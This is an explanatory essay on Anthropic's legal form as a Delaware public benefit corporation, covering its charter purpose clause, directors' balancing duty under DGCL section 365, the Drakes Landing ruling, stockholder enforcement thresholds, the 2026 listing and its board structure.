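# Anthropic as a Delaware public benefit corporation: its stated purpose and what the law requires

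## What Anthropic's charter says and what a public benefit corporation is

Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models, is legally named Anthropic, PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit Delaware corporation whose charter names a specific public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside profit. Anthropic's named benefit concerns the responsible development of advanced AI for the good of humanity. The founders chose this form in 2021 and kept it when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's legal duties as a public benefit corporation depend on a few sections of Delaware law and one sentence of the charter.

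### Charters, boards and stockholders

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who own it. Founders create one by filing a certificate of incorporation, usually called the charter, with a state government. The charter sets the company's purpose, its classes of stock and each class's voting rights. Stockholders own the shares and elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and oversees the managers, who run the business from day to day. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and to put the interests of the corporation and its stockholders ahead of their own.

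In a 2023 post about its governance, Anthropic argued that under this arrangement, every means of holding directors accountable gives them a reason to favor stockholders' financial interests, whatever the law might allow in theory. Only stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them, and companies often pay directors partly in stock. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the directors of a conventional corporation may put customers or the general public ahead of stockholders, and Anthropic did not take a side.

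Under section 101 of the Delaware Code's corporation law, a company may form for any lawful business or purpose. Most conventional charters state only that, which gives directors little basis for weighing other aims against shareholders' financial interests. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story (Ortutay, 2026), includes an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley. Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, Gadinis says, rejecting his bid would have breached their fiduciary duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a PBC could have treated the forum's future as a reason in its own right.

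### What makes a corporation a PBC

Delaware's provisions on PBCs took effect on August 1, 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations* in the online casebook H2O. They are sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL), in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. A PBC must follow all the ordinary rules for Delaware corporations except where those sections add to or change them.

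Section 362 requires a PBC's charter to state in its heading that the company is a PBC and to identify, in its statement of purpose, at least one specific public benefit for the company to promote. The statute defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on some category of people, entities, communities or interests, other than stockholders as stockholders. Its open-ended list of examples names eleven kinds of effect, including artistic, religious, scientific and technological ones. Section 362 does not set a test for how specific or worthwhile the benefit must be. It does require directors, in running the company, to balance the named benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects.

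A PBC is a for-profit corporation, not a charity. It has stockholders, may pay them dividends, and is taxed like other companies. A nonprofit has no stockholders and cannot distribute its surplus to the people who control it, but it may qualify for tax exemption. Section 363 bars mergers between a PBC and a nonprofit corporation without stock. A US nonprofit, such as OpenAI's, must also describe its mission in public tax filings each year, so readers can track changes in the wording. Anthropic has no equivalent obligation, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out.

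"B Corp" is a separate, private certification that the nonprofit B Lab grants to companies that meet its standards. A company becomes a PBC by filing the right charter and doesn't need an outside assessor's approval. Under section 366, a PBC may write a third-party standard or certification into its charter or bylaws, but the law does not require one.

A PBC's purpose is more than a promise because it is written into the company's charter and a statute attaches a duty to it. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, as Ortutay recalls, but the motto bound nobody.

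### How the wording changed

The 2021 charter committed the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version that Willison compared, up to 2024, keeps the first half but ends with "for the long term benefit of humanity".

The public has these texts because Zach Stein-Perlman, a blogger who writes about AI companies' safety practices, obtained the current charter and its predecessors from the State of Delaware in 2024. Stein-Perlman described them in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, but mainly wanted details of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of financially disinterested trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors, and remarked only "We already knew this" about the purpose clause. The documents remained in a shared online folder, which Willison came across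 in February 2026 when a reader asked about Anthropic's mission statements and Claude, Anthropic's model, found the folder in a search.

Neither writer says when or why the wording changed, and Anthropic's 2023 post uses the newer wording without mentioning the older one. Willison found the old ending only in the earliest document, so the first revision after it seems to have introduced the new one. Companies normally restate their charters when they sell a new series of preferred stock, and Anthropic's Series A investment documents date from 2021. The founders may well have rewritten the purpose within the company's first year, though this is an inference from ordinary practice that neither writer reports.

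The 2021 ending reads as if its drafter had worked from section 362's list of sample effects, which includes both "cultural" and "technological." The later ending drops the kinds of improvement and adds a time horizon. Its phrase "long term benefit" also covers prevented harm more easily than "improvement," which suggests a gain over the present. A company that averts a catastrophe may leave people exactly where they were, but averting it still counts as a benefit under the statute.

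Anthropic kept this version of its purpose when it registered its shares in October. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI, also for humanity's long-term benefit. This differs from the charter only in using nouns instead of verbs. The company attached its restated charter to the registration and filed it again with an amendment on November 2. According to the trade journalist Luis Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, that amendment did not substantively change the governance structure. Investors therefore bought shares in a company whose stated purpose had kept its wording for at least three years, and anyone can now read the restated charter without requesting it from Delaware.

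### Reading the clause phrase by phrase

The charter does not seem to define the key words in its purpose clause. Stein-Perlman, who reports lacking the legal background to assess the document properly, judged the 2024 charter to be standard apart from that clause and the provisions on the trust, the board and amendments. Sections 361 to 368 do not define the words either. That leaves readers with their ordinary English meanings, which allow several interpretations of the clause.

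In section 362, a public benefit is an effect on people. Anthropic's charter instead names an activity, "to responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI, and mentions the effect on humanity only as the activity's aim. Developing advanced AI is therefore part of the company's purpose. The founders could have named a different benefit, such as getting the world safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. A company with that purpose could promote it by lobbying, by studying other firms' models, or by shutting down, whereas Anthropic's purpose does not by itself favor ending its AI development.

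A board that did want to stop would rely on the word "responsibly". It modifies both verbs in the purpose clause, so the purpose seems to exclude AI that nobody can develop responsibly, and directors who halted a dangerous project could fairly claim to be following the charter. But the clause doesn't define responsibility. It could mean following the customary practice of rival laboratories, complying with the company's own policies, or doing whatever a cautious regulator would accept, and the same model might meet one of these standards and fail another. Section 362 describes a PBC as intended to operate in a "responsible and sustainable manner" but doesn't define those words either. The charter's purpose clause also doesn't include the words "safe" or "safety", which are prominent in Anthropic's public statements.

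"Maintain" most naturally means running the models already released, repairing their flaws, and watching for misuse. The word could be used to argue for withdrawing a defective model, or for keeping an old one available to people who depend on it. In either case there is AI to look after, so "maintain" does not suggest abstaining from building AI any more than "develop" does.

The clause sets no threshold for "advanced AI", and what counts as advanced changes as the field progresses. A system that led the world in 2021 is far behind in 2026. If "advanced" means advanced for its time, a company that stopped improving its models and only maintained them would gradually cease to fit its stated purpose, but it would still fit if the word refers to a fixed standard. The clause does not require Anthropic to be first, or even near the front. The company's 2023 post argues that effective safety research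 depends on building frontier models, but that is a view about strategy, and directors could abandon it without amending the charter.

With "long-term benefit" the difficulty is measurement. The phrase sets no horizon and no way of netting gains against losses. It would support holding back a profitable model to avoid a later disaster, and it would equally support accepting disruption now for the sake of medical advances in twenty years. Anthropic has supplied its own content. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, sets out how the company defines success against its charter. Its five headings, which the company calls pillars, are:

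- solving the technical problems of AI safety
- making safe practice universal, with law behind it
- strengthening democracy and global stability
- expanding prosperity and human flourishing
- sharing AI's benefits with everyone

Experts who spoke to Ortutay thought the company had wide leeway because it decides how to measure its own benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubted that people immersed in Silicon Valley would even ask the right questions about it. The criticism is fair, but it applies at least as much to Delaware's statute as to Anthropic, because Section 366 has every PBC's board set its own objectives and choose the standards for judging them.

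Finally, "humanity" is about the widest group the charter could name. The advantage of this breadth is that no favored group, whether customers, Americans or people now living, can claim the purpose for itself. But people's interests sometimes conflict, and someone then has to decide between them. For example, the third pillar on the website of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* includes the aim that democracies hold the lead in AI. That aim may be good for people in general, but it is a contested political judgment that the company reached without guidance from the charter's text.

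### Why Anthropic chose the form

Anthropic's 2023 post bases its reasoning on externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Unlike customers, workers and suppliers, the general public does not deal with a company directly and cannot bargain over terms. Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to protect the public less well as these effects grow. It thinks that AI's effects may be larger than any before, from national security risks and economic disruption to great gains in health, and that law and custom have not caught up. Incorporating as a PBC gives the board what the post calls "legal latitude" to weigh such effects against stockholders' interests. The post's example is a decision whether to deploy a particular AI system, so Anthropic reads its purpose as compatible with holding a system back.

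In the same post, Anthropic acknowledges that PBC status lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them answerable to the public or give them an incentive to consider its interests. Anthropic gave this as its reason for adding the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article published on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum in October 2023, gives a second account. It was written by John Morley, a professor at Yale Law School, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They disclose that they served as Anthropic's outside counsel in designing and drafting the trust, and the company's S-1 lists Wilson Sonsini among the lawyers on the share offering. Their article is therefore good evidence of what the founders wanted but much weaker evidence that the design works. According to the article, the founders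 believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful while outside constraints on its developers were still missing. They also believed that safety and commercial success go together, since a company can lead on safety only if it leads in technology and sales. They wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to responsibility and still earn investors a return, and organizing as a PBC was the first step.

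Much depends on the belief that safety and profit go together. In its post, Anthropic claims only that the two rarely conflict in day-to-day decisions, and it worries about extreme events. Kreps, who is outside the company, similarly argues that the real test comes if the public benefit turns out to be costly.

Anthropic has also changed how it describes the legal effect of being a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance the three sets of interests. On the cover of its S-1, it writes that it is "required to" balance them. The later wording matches the statute, which uses "shall". The latitude that Anthropic valued in 2023 is in how directors balance these interests.

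### The stock market listing

On June 1, Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its registration to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, and it filed the public S-1 on October 26. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. Existing stockholders were selling about 24 million of those shares, so the company did not receive the money for them. Trading began on the Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT. The sale was the largest initial public offering in history, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion before falling to around $95 that afternoon.

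The total rose when the deal closed the next day, because the underwriters, the banks that handled the sale, bought another 147 million shares under their option. This brought the offering to about $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received about $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, separately bought about $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. Few PBCs are publicly traded. Ortutay names the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all much smaller than Anthropic. Veeva became a PBC in 2021, eight years after it went public.

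## How directors must balance the three interests and how a court reviews them

Section 365(a) of the DGCL requires directors to balance the three interests. Subsection (b) protects directors who make balancing decisions properly, and (c) limits their personal risk if they fail to balance. The duty is broad, but a court can review only a small part of how directors carry it out.

### What section 365 requires

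Subsection (a) of the Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) applies section 362's requirement to the board, which must balance stockholders' pecuniary interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit. The statute does not rank or weight the three interests, set a minimum for each, or define who counts as materially affected. For Anthropic, that group could plausibly include customers, employees, people whose jobs its models replace, and people whom a misused model might harm. Their interests will often coincide with the long-term benefit of humanity, but they can conflict with it. For example, a model that speeds up drug discovery may benefit humanity over fifty years while harming the laboratory staff it replaces next year.

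The safe harbor in subsection (b) treats a director's balancing decision as satisfying the director's fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Read literally, the last condition rules out only decisions that every sensible person would reject, so a judge cannot overrule the board just because the judge would have struck a different balance. The subsection also provides that directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit, which affects who can sue.

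Under the first of subsection (c)'s two rules, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would do so at a conventional corporation. Without this rule, any director paid partly in shares might lose the safe harbor whenever profit was at stake.

The second rule concerns directors' personal liability. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Lawyers call this exculpation. A company can also indemnify directors who acted in good faith, which means covering their legal costs and liabilities. Under subsection (c), a failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for either purpose, so both protections usually still apply.

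A charter can reverse this second rule. *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (Glover and Korn, 2026), from the law firm Gibson Dunn, advises PBCs to check whether theirs does. Stein-Perlman judged Anthropic's 2024 charter to be standard except for a few provisions on other subjects, which suggests that the company had kept the default then. The restated charter would show whether the default still applies, which affects how much Anthropic's directors have at stake today.

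### The conventional standard

Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for corporate disputes, has a settled view of whose interests a conventional board can put first, though lawyers may disagree. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) restated that directors must try to maximize the company's long-term value for its stockholders, and may consider other groups "only instrumentally to advance that end". A conventional board can raise wages because it expects better-paid staff to earn the company more but, unlike a PBC's board, it can't raise them at stockholders' lasting expense just because the staff deserve it.

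Delaware judges also distinguish the standard of conduct, which is what they expect of directors, from the standard of review, which is the test they apply when someone sues. Directors should always take reasonable care. But under the business judgment rule, the default test, a court finds a breach of this duty only if the directors were grossly negligent, which in corporate law means something close to reckless. Under a stricter test, enhanced scrutiny, the court decides whether the directors acted within a range of reasonable choices. The strictest test, entire fairness, requires a fair process and a fair price.

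Courts normally apply enhanced scrutiny to sales of control. They also apply the Revlon rule, named after a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision, which requires directors of a conventional corporation who sell control to get the best price reasonably available for stockholders. The Delaware cases are unclear about whether Revlon is a standard of conduct, a standard of review or both. This hardly matters at a conventional corporation, where directors are supposed to pursue stockholder value anyway, but it matters a great deal at a PBC, because a duty to pursue only the best price contradicts a duty to balance price against other interests. For thirteen years after Delaware created the PBC form, no written decision addressed the conflict.

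### The MPower financing

*Drakes Landing* concerned MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC that lends to international students attending American colleges. MPower had made more than $600 million in loans and seemed to be approaching profitability in late 2024. But its agreements with its lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it had tried and failed to sell new shares at more than $20 each.

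Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its common stock. On January 20 they offered $15 million. On January 30, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added an option to convert their existing debt into stock at $2.04 a share. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last financing round, in 2021. Full conversion would give the two firms nearly 85% of the stock and leave all other stockholders with about 15%.

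The two directors Tilden Park had placed on MPower's board did not vote when the board provisionally accepted the terms on January 31. The board then gave the decision to a special committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital, and told Gordian to look for the same money with less dilution. Interested investors had from March 6 to March 15 to study the company's records and make offers. A group of existing stockholders proposed to raise $20 million themselves, but Gordian turned them away.

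Stockholders with more than half of MPower's stock wrote to the board in March to object and to demand a vote. The company's counsel and chief executive had also recommended a vote. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a stockholder vote. The lenders agreed to lend about $28 million and gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new share issues, mergers and the hiring or firing of managers.

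Holders of nearly 30% of the stock sued the committee for breach of fiduciary duty and the lenders for aiding the breach. The defendants moved to dismiss, so the court took the complaint's factual allegations as true and asked whether the plaintiffs could conceivably win on them. On July 29, 2026, Cook ruled that they could not and dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again.

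### What the court held

Cook held that the Revlon rule, which requires directors selling control to get the best price, does not apply to PBC directors as a standard of conduct. A board that must get the best price can't also obey section 365(a). Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm known for defending boards against takeovers, wrote on the day of the ruling that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests when they sell control.

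The standard of review is less certain. Selling control tempts directors and their advisers to serve themselves, and Cook observed that this danger remains when the company is a PBC. A court might therefore apply what the opinion calls "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. Cook did not decide the question because the safe harbor was enough to resolve the case.

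The plaintiffs had to plead facts suggesting that the committee's decision failed one of the safe harbor's conditions. They conceded that the committee members were disinterested. Cook considered two possible tests for whether the members were informed, a word the statute does not define. Under the business judgment rule, the plaintiffs needed to show gross negligence, which they admitted they could not do. Under enhanced scrutiny, they needed to plead that the directors had failed to take reasonable steps to inform themselves about the three interests in section 365(a). The complaint challenged only the search for a better deal, which concerns stockholders' money. It did not address what the committee knew about the effects on students or anyone else.

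Lawyers read this part of the ruling in different ways. Glover and Korn take it to suggest that a plaintiff must show an unreasonable failure on all three interests. The law firm Morrison Foerster adds that a director might then defeat such a claim by showing that he or she considered any one of them. That reading would leave little of the balancing duty for courts to enforce, because a board would count as informed even if it studied the price closely and ignored the public benefit, or the reverse. Cook did not need to go so far, since these plaintiffs had alleged nothing about two of the three interests. A later judge could require directors to be reasonably informed about each one. For Anthropic, the choice between these readings could decide whether a stockholder has a case after showing that the board knew the finances well but ignored safety evidence.

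The safe harbor's last condition, that some person of sound judgment could approve the decision, turned out to be the test for waste. Waste is an exchange so one-sided that the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives. Courts rarely find waste. MPower got money it urgently needed, so the deal was not waste, even if the terms were harsh.

The claim against the lenders also failed. Most of Delaware's protections for directors limit what a court can order against them, and may leave outsiders who helped them liable. Section 365(b) instead treats the directors as having satisfied their duties, so there is no breach that an outsider could have aided. A good process by a PBC's board therefore gives some protection to an investor who negotiates with it, although Glover and Korn point out that a controlling stockholder could still face a claim over its own conduct.

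### Why the claim that nobody balanced failed

In their brief opposing the motion, the plaintiffs argued that the committee had done no balancing at all, since no record showed any. This seems to be the strongest argument anyone could make under section 365, but it failed for two procedural reasons. It was not in the complaint, and Delaware does not let plaintiffs add allegations through a later brief. It was also only an assertion, because the plaintiffs had no facts about what the committee had discussed, and Cook would not infer from their lack of evidence that the discussion never took place. They could have demanded the company's records before suing but chose not to.

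Better evidence might not have won the plaintiffs damages either. Cook accepted that a plaintiff could conceivably plead bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance. But under section 365(c), a failure to balance is not bad faith for exculpation purposes unless there is a conflict of interest, and MPower's charter had an exculpation clause. The defendants never raised section 365(c), so Cook discussed it only in a footnote. If the footnote is right, disinterested directors could ignore two of the three interests and, under an ordinary charter, owe stockholders no damages. A court might still order the company to stop or reverse the decision, because exculpation protects directors only from money damages. The MPower plaintiffs had asked for such an order but dropped the request at oral argument.

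The ruling does not establish that MPower's committee balanced the three interests. The court made no finding that the directors discussed students or that students gained from the deal. In this case, the PBC statute protected directors from stockholders without anyone having to show that the public benefit had influenced them.

Law firms that advise boards have mostly welcomed the decision. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that an informed and disinterested PBC board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their firm, Wilson Sonsini, represents Anthropic, but firms without that connection read the safe harbor similarly. In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, Greco and Guarnera (2026) call it in effect a statutory business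 judgment rule. They advise boards to record their consideration of each interest in the minutes. The ruling doesn't require this, but such minutes would make it much harder to plead that the directors never balanced the interests.

Glover and Korn warned in August that the decision might be appealed. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), published in September, mentions no appeal, and no report of one had appeared by early December. The ruling appears to stand, but it is one trial judge's decision on an unusually thin complaint, and the Delaware Supreme Court has not yet considered the question.

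### Delaying or releasing a model

To see how the test might work at Anthropic, suppose the company has finished a model that its finance staff expect to earn $3 billion over three months, and customers have signed contracts. Anthropic's testers then report that the model gives unskilled attackers real help in breaking into hospital networks, and ask for three more months to fix it.

In one version, the board delays after reading the testers' report, hearing the finance chief's estimate of the lost revenue, and asking which customers the delay would hurt. The share price falls and a stockholder sues, but the suit would probably fail. The directors informed themselves about all three interests. They own stock, but under section 365(c) that alone does not make them conflicted. The delay was not waste, because the company gave up revenue in exchange for a lower risk of a disaster and of the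 lawsuits and regulation that might follow.

In the other version, the board has the same report and the same estimates, and releases the model on schedule. The directors reason that hospitals can use it to find and repair their own weaknesses, that rivals already sell models nearly as capable, and that the revenue will pay for safety research. A stockholder sues, claiming that the board neglected the company's public benefit purpose. The directors are just as well informed and disinterested as before, and the company receives $3 billion. This suit would probably fail too. Neither version involves a sale of control, so a court would have little reason to look beyond gross negligence.

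The purpose clause doesn't settle the matter, since directors could cite "responsibly" to justify a delay or "develop" to justify a release. A defect in how they decided would change the result. If they had refused to look at the testers' report, they might count as uninformed. A director with a large personal stake in a customer waiting for the model would probably not be disinterested, and would lose the safe harbor. That would not prove a breach, but it would let the court look more closely. A poor argument for release would not have the same effect, even if most safety researchers rejected it, provided that the directors had considered the evidence. The safe harbor covers only duties to the company and its stockholders, so a hospital that suffered an attack could still sue Anthropic under other law.

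Anthropic's own procedures complicate the example. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the company's registration statement describes release decisions as case by case and allows for delaying a model, restricting access to it or withholding it from general use. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose much of the risk. The board in the second version used a form of that argument, so it might also need the trustees' approval. Many other releases may never go to the board for a decision. Section 365(b) protects directors,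 but its text does not mention officers who are not on the board.

Sharma, who sits on an international committee that writes AI standards, wants boards, before approving any launch, to have the finance chief model whether the company can afford a 90-day delay. This would also give the board good evidence that it had informed itself about stockholders' interests, whatever it decided.

A conventional corporation's board would probably win both suits as well. It could argue that a delay served stockholders by protecting the company's reputation and avoiding liability, and courts rarely second-guess such reasoning. Public benefit status mainly gives Anthropic's directors the freedom to state their real reason. They could record that they delayed the model to protect hospitals, even if they expected stockholders to end up poorer.

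### Selling the company

The public benefit form can change the outcome when a board sells control. Ortutay reports Gadinis's view that Twitter's directors could not have refused Musk's bid. That view may be a little strong, because the Revlon rule generally applies once a board has decided to sell or give up control, and a conventional board that wants to stay independent has more room to refuse. But the board would have to defend its refusal as good for stockholders, and could not rely on a belief that the bidder would run a public forum badly.

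Suppose Twitter's board had decided to sell, and a buyer it trusted had offered $40 a share against Musk's $54.20. The directors of a conventional corporation would have had to take the higher price, assuming both offers were equally certain to close. If Twitter had been a PBC with a healthy public forum as its stated benefit, *Drakes Landing* indicates that its directors could have taken the $40, as long as they were informed and disinterested. Morrison Foerster notes that some lawyers call this freedom a "sweet pill", a milder version of the poison pills that companies use to fend off takeovers.

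If Anthropic's directors ever sold control, they could accept less money from a buyer they expected to develop AI more carefully. The safe harbor would also protect them if they weighed the three interests and sold to the highest bidder.

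## Who can enforce the duty and who can change the purpose

Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, only its largest investors owned enough stock to do so. Since the listing, about $2 million of stock is enough. However, the co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust together have the votes to choose the whole board.

### Lawsuits by stockholders

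When directors harm a corporation, the claim against them belongs to the corporation, and the directors would normally decide whether to bring it. A derivative suit deals with that conflict by letting a stockholder sue on the corporation's behalf. Any money recovered goes to the corporation, so the stockholder gains only through the value of their shares.

A stockholder in a conventional Delaware corporation can bring a derivative suit with one share because section 327 of the DGCL sets no minimum holding, as Open Casebook points out. Section 367 sets a minimum for PBCs. According to FindLaw's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*, plaintiffs must own, alone or together, "at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares" on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, they need either that percentage or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.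 The earlier version of section 367 in Justia's *Derivative suits* (2019) covered only derivative suits, but the current version covers any action to enforce the balancing duty, so a stockholder can't avoid the threshold by claiming harm to themselves instead of to the company.

In May 2026 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, which made 2% of the company worth roughly $19.3 billion. Even a co-founder would probably have needed allies to sue. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder holds about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so each co-founder would own around 1.4%.

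At $83 a share, the price Anthropic charged in November, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, or roughly one in every 700,000. The $2 million threshold is the lower of the two tests for any listed company worth more than $100 million. A pension fund could easily meet it, as could a few hundred small investors acting together. An advocacy group with a rich donor could also qualify, and it could later sell the shares.

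Such a group would still have to meet the other conditions for derivative suits, which section 367 leaves in place. Under section 327, the plaintiff must have owned stock when the board made the decision at issue, so the group could not buy shares after a bad release and then sue over it. The Court of Chancery's rules also require the plaintiff either to ask the board to bring the claim or to give specific reasons why at least half of the directors could not consider that request impartially. The suit would also have to overcome the safe harbor, which defeated MPower's stockholders even though they held nearly 30% of the company.

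Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings also have less reason to take a case against directors who merely failed to balance the required interests, because exculpation usually protects those directors from paying damages.

Companies going public often adopt a clause requiring internal disputes to be heard in particular courts. If Anthropic has one, it could affect where a stockholder sues but should not prevent the suit. Section 115 of the DGCL forbids a charter or bylaw from barring such claims from Delaware courts, and section 102(f) forbids a charter from making the stockholder pay the company's legal fees.

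### What stockholders can find out

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it materially affects. The statement must include the board's objectives and standards, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The Delaware Code sets no penalty for a late or empty statement. It also does not require the company to publish the statement, but it allows the charter or bylaws to require publication.

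Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* makes much of this information public, and Anthropic plans to publish it annually, twice as often as the statute requires. For earlier years, section 366 allowed Anthropic to report only to its stockholders. The report is limited as evidence because Anthropic wrote it about itself. A stockholder who wants to know what the board discussed before a particular release needs the board's own papers.

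Section 220 of the DGCL lets a stockholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, demand to inspect certain records and go to court if the company refuses. To investigate wrongdoing, the stockholder must show some credible evidence of it. Since Delaware narrowed the section in 2025, the records have been mainly formal documents, including minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received for them. If Anthropic's testers had sent the board a report about attacks on hospitals, a stockholder could probably obtain it under a promise of confidentiality. The testers' messages to one another would normally stay private.

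Inspecting the company's records could supply the evidence that the MPower plaintiffs lacked, and Glover and Korn read the opinion as encouraging future plaintiffs to inspect records before they sue. Minutes that recorded a long discussion of revenue and nothing about safety would be far better evidence than an assertion that no balancing took place. Section 220 sets no minimum holding, so someone who owns a single share can apply. Anthropic might object that this stockholder could not bring the lawsuit, but the stockholder could reply that the records would help recruit others.

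The listing also lets investors sue under federal securities law over materially false statements in a prospectus, however few shares they own. This helps only when a statement is specific enough to be false. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will "strive to help bring humanity safely" into an age of transformative AI, and a plaintiff would have trouble proving that it had not tried. An investor can, however, check the filing's figure of 846.8 million shares for a Public Benefit Fund. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, expects publicity to matter as much as formal enforcement, because a listed company has to answer questions from many more people and wants investors to trust it.

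### People who own no stock

Claude's users, the general public and employees without shares have no claim under the PBC statute. Directors must weigh the interests of a translator whose work Claude replaces, but the translator can't sue them for failing to do so. Under section 365(b), directors owe such people no duty, and only stockholders can sue under section 367. These people can still rely on other laws that protect them, such as contract, negligence or consumer law.

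In November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and quoted the companies' own leaders on the dangers of AI. Google and Meta are conventional corporations, so the nonprofits' legal theory does not depend on a defendant being a public benefit corporation. California's unfair competition statute requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult when the main harm they fear is in the future.

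The PBC statute gives state attorneys general no special role. Under section 284 of the DGCL, Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its corporate powers or fails to use them. In theory that might apply to a PBC that had abandoned its purpose altogether, but it is hard to imagine a court dissolving a company of Anthropic's size because its directors balanced competing interests badly. California's attorney general can sue a company for deceptive or unlawful business practices, and Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco. Such a case would depend on whether the company misled people or broke some other law, not on how well its board balanced the interests named in the PBC statute.

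OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival and also a PBC, is under much closer official supervision because it began as a charity. Attorneys general oversee charitable assets, so OpenAI needed those of Delaware and California not to object when it restructured in October 2025, and they used that leverage to obtain conditions. As Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

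OpenAI also accepted a condition that, on safety and security questions, the commercial company's directors must consider only its mission and not stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's description of its own duty, on the cover of its S-1, has no such exception. In the earlier example of a model that helps attackers break into hospitals, Anthropic's directors could count $3 billion of revenue in favor of release, while OpenAI's directors could argue for release only on the ground that it served the mission.

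Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, which weakens these conditions. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that such directors may find it hard to ignore the potential profits. The chair of the safety committee sits only on the foundation's board, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Still, OpenAI made its commitments to public officials who can go to court over them. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has had a similar chance to bargain with it, and it relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust instead.

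### Who elects the directors

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share, at most 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
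| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Only where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election of the trust's directors | None |

The board has seven seats. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three directors and the other stockholders elect three more, though in practice the co-founders choose the second three because their Class F share outvotes everyone else. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

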